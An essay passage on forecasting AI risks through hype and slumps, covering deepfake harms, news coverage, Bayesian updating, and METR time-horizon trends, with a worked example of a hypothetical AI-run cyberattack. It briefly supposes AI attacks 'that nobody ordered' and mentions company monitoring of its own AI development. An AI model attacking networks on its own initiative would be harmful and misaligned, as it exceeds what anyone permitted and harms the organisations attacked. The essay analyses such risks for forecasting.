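Sexual deepfakes were already spreading when Brundage and colleagues finished their list. They described face-swapped pornographic videos that had appeared on Reddit in late 2017, but discussed them as an early sign that people would stop believing what they saw. The passage did not consider the harm to the women in the videos. Weidinger and colleagues did not cover image models, so the absence of sexual deepfakes from their list does not mean they judged the risk to be small.

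Others did recognise the harm. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron discussed sexual exploitation in a 2018 paper on deepfakes. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornography made without consent. Most public warnings about deepfakes at that time concerned politics, although almost all the known victims were women in sexual videos.

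Better image generators then removed the need for technical skill. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. Some of these may not have shown real people without their consent. Even so, this harm reached a large scale much more clearly than election deepfakes did, though it received less attention in the early lists.

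### What attracts public attention

News coverage of AI has tended to follow companies' announcements more than evidence of harm. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018 and found that nearly 60 per cent centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. That year, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first such death. The study measured what the articles were about but did not test what caused coverage to rise or fall.

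Newspapers' "AI anxiety", described earlier, also jumped after a launch, that of ChatGPT. But harm can attract attention when a case is striking enough. Sexual deepfakes became a major news story in January 2024, when fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, more than six years after the first such videos. Reports about chatbots and delusions multiplied after families described particular cases. A forecaster who judged these risks by the volume of coverage would have reacted years late to sexual deepfakes and too strongly to election deepfakes.

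### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics say that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, for example, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. These critics assume that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, randomly assigning participants to read headlines about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe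 but no less worried about present harms. Participants in every group were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against crowding out in the minds of individual readers, at least over a short time. It does not settle whether crowding out happens in institutions. A newspaper has one front page, a parliament has limited hours, and a grant-maker cannot spend the same $1 million on both extinction risk and deepfake victims. But warnings of catastrophe could also increase the total attention and funding for AI risks by making AI a more important subject. To find out, researchers would have to track coverage, laws and funding for both kinds of risk over several years and check whether one fell when the other rose.

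## Making a forecast of AI risk in a boom or a slump

Press coverage is a poor guide to which AI harms will come, and so are share prices and Gartner's labels. A forecaster can keep changes of mood out of an estimate by taking the same steps in the same order each time:

1. Write a question that somebody can check on a stated date.
2. Split it into capability, use and harm.
3. Take a base rate from past cases.
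4. Extrapolate a measured trend, if there is one.
5. Combine the parts.
6. Write down what would change the estimate.
7. Set a date to revisit it, and keep to that date whatever the news.

The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative. They show how the method works and are not estimates of real risks.

### How far hype should move an estimate

Hype is some evidence that a technology will succeed, because promising technologies attract more of it than hopeless ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a new AI product a 20 per cent chance of success, then learns that companies and newspapers are hyping it heavily. Suppose 80 per cent of successful products are heavily hyped, as are 60 per cent of failures. Of 100 such products, 20 will succeed and 80 will fail. Heavy hype will surround 16 of the successes and 48 of the failures. Since 16 of the 64 hyped products succeed, the forecaster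 should raise the estimate only from 20 to 25 per cent.

For the same reason, a slump is weak evidence. If half of successful products and 60 per cent of failures go through one, a slump lowers a product's estimated chance of success from 20 to 17 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for AI. If the product instead passed a test that 80 per cent of successes pass, but only 10 per cent of failures, the estimate would rise from 20 to 67 per cent.

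Forecasters can also count the same hype more than once. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of successes with the evidence ÷ share of failures with it)

so heavy hype multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. Someone who reads three articles about one announcement and applies the rule each time will reach 37 per cent instead of 25, having learned only one thing.

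### A question that somebody can check

In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted a warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself. He saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. The warning has a deadline but no numerical probability, so one reader could take "reasonable" to mean 5 per cent and another 40. They might also disagree about whether a thousand deaths would count.

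A more precise question might be whether a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI will cause at least $2 billion in damage by the end of 2028. The forecaster should also name who will decide the answer, such as a government agency or a large insurer, and say whether an attack that nobody ordered would count, which has become a practical concern since the Hugging Face break-in.

### Capability, use and harm

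The cyberattack question splits into three parts, each with a probability that assumes the part before it has happened.

| Part | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2027, a model has a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 167 hours, about a working month | 0.6 |
| Use | Such a model attacks the networks of large organisations by the end of 2028, on someone's orders or not | 0.5 |
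| Harm | At least one of these attacks causes $2 billion in damage by then | 0.1 |

A weaker model might also cause the damage, and the forecaster should add that probability separately. If the capability does not arrive (0.4), there might be a 0.3 chance of attacks with weaker models and a 0.02 chance that one does $2 billion of damage. This adds only 0.24 percentage points. The forecaster should also keep the number of parts small, because adding steps can make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps that each look 80 per cent likely multiply to 11 per cent.

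### Base rates and the choice of comparison

If something has never happened, its base rate is not necessarily zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for such cases. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* years, its chance next year is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Suppose no attack of the relevant kind has ever happened. Using Laplace's rule of succession, a forecaster who counts 20 years of large-scale computer crime would put the chance of an attack at 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent, a year. Counting only the two years in which AI agents have been able to run attacks raises the estimate to 1 in 4, mostly because two years is too short a period to learn much from. The lower estimate assumes that AI attacks will resemble earlier ones.

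The same disagreement arises over AI as a whole. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They argued that such technologies transform economies over decades, because people must turn new methods into products and organisations must then rearrange their work around them. If they are right, earlier technologies provide useful base rates, and people will usually have time to respond to dangers.

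Critics of comparing AI to electricity reply that AI, unlike electricity, could do research on itself. If it speeds up that research, it could improve faster than institutions can adapt, and no earlier technology would be a good comparison. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, observes that people who consider AI a normal technology, himself included, tend to watch markets, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Hype affects both markets and industry opinion, so it would be better to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

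### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades, so a technology can help to improve itself without running away. It matters more whether each generation shortens the wait for the next. Suppose one generation takes 12 months and each later one takes *k* times as long as the one before. If *k* is 0.7, the waits are 12 months, 8.4, 5.9 and so on, and even an endless series of generations would fit into

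12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If *k* is more than 1, each improvement takes longer to arrive than the last. For example, a new generation of AI might make research 1.5 times as fast while the next improvement takes twice as much work. Then *k* is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, and progress slows even though AI is speeding up research.

The most important evidence of a loop is METR's November 2026 estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change.

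Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also lists METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

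The acceleration is much harder to see in public models. thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released and outsiders cannot test. METR (2026) said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations.

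If AI were doubling the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI's results should show it. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the index has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17 per cent faster, although the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not match exactly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

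AI systems have done less well when researchers have tested them directly on AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cut it by about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. METR estimates that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent reduction, though it calls this figure very uncertain. At that rate, people might have achieved about 4 per cent for the same money. Newer models may do better.

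Models seem particularly weak at choosing what to work on. METR later asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI staff said most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. In a response printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

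AI is therefore probably speeding up AI research, perhaps by a great deal at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that each generation of models will keep shortening the time needed to develop the next. Even so, the likely speed-up makes past technologies an unreliable guide to how fast AI capabilities will grow, though they are still a reasonable guide to how quickly organisations change their habits, including how quickly they fix weaknesses in their software.

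### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

The capability part of the cyberattack question depends on when a model will reach a time horizon of 167 hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. To reach 167 hours, the horizon has to double

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 times

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

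| Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | 25 months | Early 2028 |

The slowest row is worth taking seriously. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress since 2024 has been unusually fast because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They can't keep increasing it at the same rate once it makes up a large share of their computing budget. But if AI speeds up research more each year, even the 89-day row could be too slow.

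The starting figure of 12 hours is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the wait would then be anywhere from about 5 to 20 months. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said it had corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The 12-hour horizon includes the correction, but the doubling times of 89 and 196 days do not. They should lengthen by only a few days, because a 20 per cent cut is about a third of one doubling. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR left out its published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which adds two to five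 months to the waits in the table.

None of the tasks in that version of the test was longer than 30 hours, so it could not have measured a horizon of 167 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the Mythos preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. Starting from Mythos gives almost the same dates as the table. On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Anyone making this forecast now should start from the new results and check whether the new tasks have changed the trend.

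Some doublings in the length of task AI can complete may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extrapolating from a trend that includes the easier range may underestimate how hard later doublings will be.

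### What a time horizon means in real work

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. A main author of METR's original paper stressed in a January post (METR, 2026) that this does not mean the model can work alone for 12 hours. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people.

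OpenAI has published figures from its own researchers' work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents' estimated success on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. METR's model can turn these figures into rough time horizons. It gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch AI's index also uses. The 80 per cent horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The last two rows of the table come from fitting this curve to the middle of each range of task lengths.

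| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. But the result helps explain why people disagree about the trend. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80 per cent horizon barely moved. Naam, who concentrates on 80 per cent success, estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long.

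A forecaster has to choose a success rate that suits the harm. An attacker who can try a thousand companies may need to succeed only occasionally, so even a 50 per cent horizon (the length of task an AI system completes half the time) could be too strict. A company that wants an AI system to do its accounts needs a success rate far above 80 per cent.

Even a measured trend can be part of the hype. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study METR's chart closely and AI companies compete for the best score on it. This gives companies a reason to improve at the kinds of tasks METR uses, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

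Two of the three dates in the trend table fall before the end of 2027, and the third falls soon after. Given the doubts about the starting figure and the measure, 0.6 is a reasonable value for the capability part, though 0.4 or 0.8 would also be defensible.

### Combining the parts

The chance of a $2 billion attack by the main route is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. The next table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

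| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Halve capability to 0.3 "for hype" | 1.5% |
| Make capability certain | 5% |
| Lower harm to 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Raise harm to 0.3 | 9% |

Arguments about whether AI is overhyped mostly concern the capability part, but here even certainty that AI will have the capability would raise the estimate only to 5 per cent. The harm part could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.3, so the result could vary thirtyfold. The forecaster would learn more from studying how often large companies share the same software, how fast they repair it and how long they take to recover from an attack than from another month of claims about the next model.

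If a capability were almost certain to cause harm, for instance because it had no peaceful use and there was no defence against it, most of the uncertainty in the forecast would be about when it would arrive.

### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

Forecasters are less likely to be swayed by the mood of a boom or slump if they decide beforehand which news would change their forecast. For the cyberattack question, they might raise the probability for the capability part to 0.8 if a tester reports a horizon of 60 hours by June 2027, and cut it to 0.3 if the best measured horizon does not double in a year. They might raise the probability for the harm part to 0.2 if an AI-run attack does $200 million of damage. A fall in share prices alone would not change the forecast, but a large cut in companies' spending on chips might.

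Somebody has to be able to measure the forecast event accurately enough. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In its public risk report of August 2026, it estimated that the speed-up was less than double.

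The version that METR read in private was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might already have crossed the line. When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2. A company in this position could act when the top of the range reaches the line, and accept that it will sometimes act too early.

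Cotra's forecasts are a good example of how to write down an estimate and revisit it. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about 5 hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. She published a range as well as a median, so readers could see how surprised she should be when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards.

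She revisited the forecast in March because of this striking result, which is natural but can bias her estimates. People who revisit a forecast only after alarming news will keep raising their estimates, or lowering them if they revisit it only after disappointments. Forecasters who use fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, also take the quiet months into account.

### Mistakes that push the estimate up or down

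Lowering a forecast of AI risk because AI is in the Trough of Disillusionment usually makes the forecast too low. Under Gartner's categories in September 2026, the same product could be both in the trough and at the peak. The roughly 40 per cent chance that a technology recovers from the trough is about adoption, and a model that few businesses want can still be dangerous to them.

Discounting for hype twice has the same effect. A forecaster might lower the capability part from 0.8 to 0.6 because companies exaggerate, then halve it because people say AI is in a bubble. Both changes correct for the same exaggeration, and together they reduce the combined estimate from 4 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A single correction based on the record of similar forecasts is safer. That record doesn't support a general discount, since forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have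 overestimated them.

People who treat a fall in the stock market as a fall in risk will also usually underestimate the risk. A crash could lower the capability part of the forecast by delaying new models, but existing models would remain as capable as before. Failing companies might dismiss their security staff, and attackers could rent computing power more cheaply. Overall, the risk could rise or fall.

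Forecasters who treat a late harm as a refuted one will again set their estimates too low. They would have made this mistake with AI-run intrusions, which arrived after the five years that Brundage and colleagues had considered. The absence of harm is still evidence, however, and a forecaster who never lowers an estimate, however many deadlines pass, will end up too high. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a danger is real and, if it is, a 20 per cent chance each year that it causes visible harm. After three years without such harm, the chance that the danger is real should fall to 18 per cent, because a real danger would cause no visible harm for that long about half the time. If the harm takes at least ten years to appear, as with asbestos, three quiet years should not lower the estimate at all.

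### When the costs are unequal

A low probability can still justify expensive precautions. Suppose a group of banks can spend $20 million on defences that would halve the chance of the $2 billion attack. If the chance of attack is 3 per cent, the defences save an average of 0.03 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $30 million, so they are worth buying. The banks break even at 2 per cent. If they halve the estimate to 1.5 per cent to allow for hype, the expected saving drops to $15 million and they don't buy the defences.

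The same calculation shows how much better information is worth. Suppose the harm part is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which average 0.1. Without knowing which, the banks buy the defences and gain $10 million on average. If they could learn the value from a study first, they would skip the defences in the mild case, gaining nothing, and buy them in the severe case, gaining $34 million. Their average gain would then be $17 million, so they should be willing to pay up to $7 million for the study.

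The costs affect what the banks should do, but not how likely the attack is. Raising the forecast from 3 per cent to 30 per cent to make people act would mislead everyone whose costs are different, such as a small firm for which the same defences would be wasteful. It would also damage the forecaster's record and make the next warning less credible. It is more honest to give the 3 per cent and explain that the precaution pays for itself above 2 per cent.

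How likely advanced AI is by a given date is also a separate question from whether to prepare for it. In November 2026, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, but argued that it is a bad plan to assume there will be more time. He was equally critical of plans that fail if the crucial events come after 2027. A government that takes both possibilities seriously might first pay for measures useful on either timetable, such as faster repair of software. It could keep more disruptive measures ready and decide in advance which test results would trigger them.
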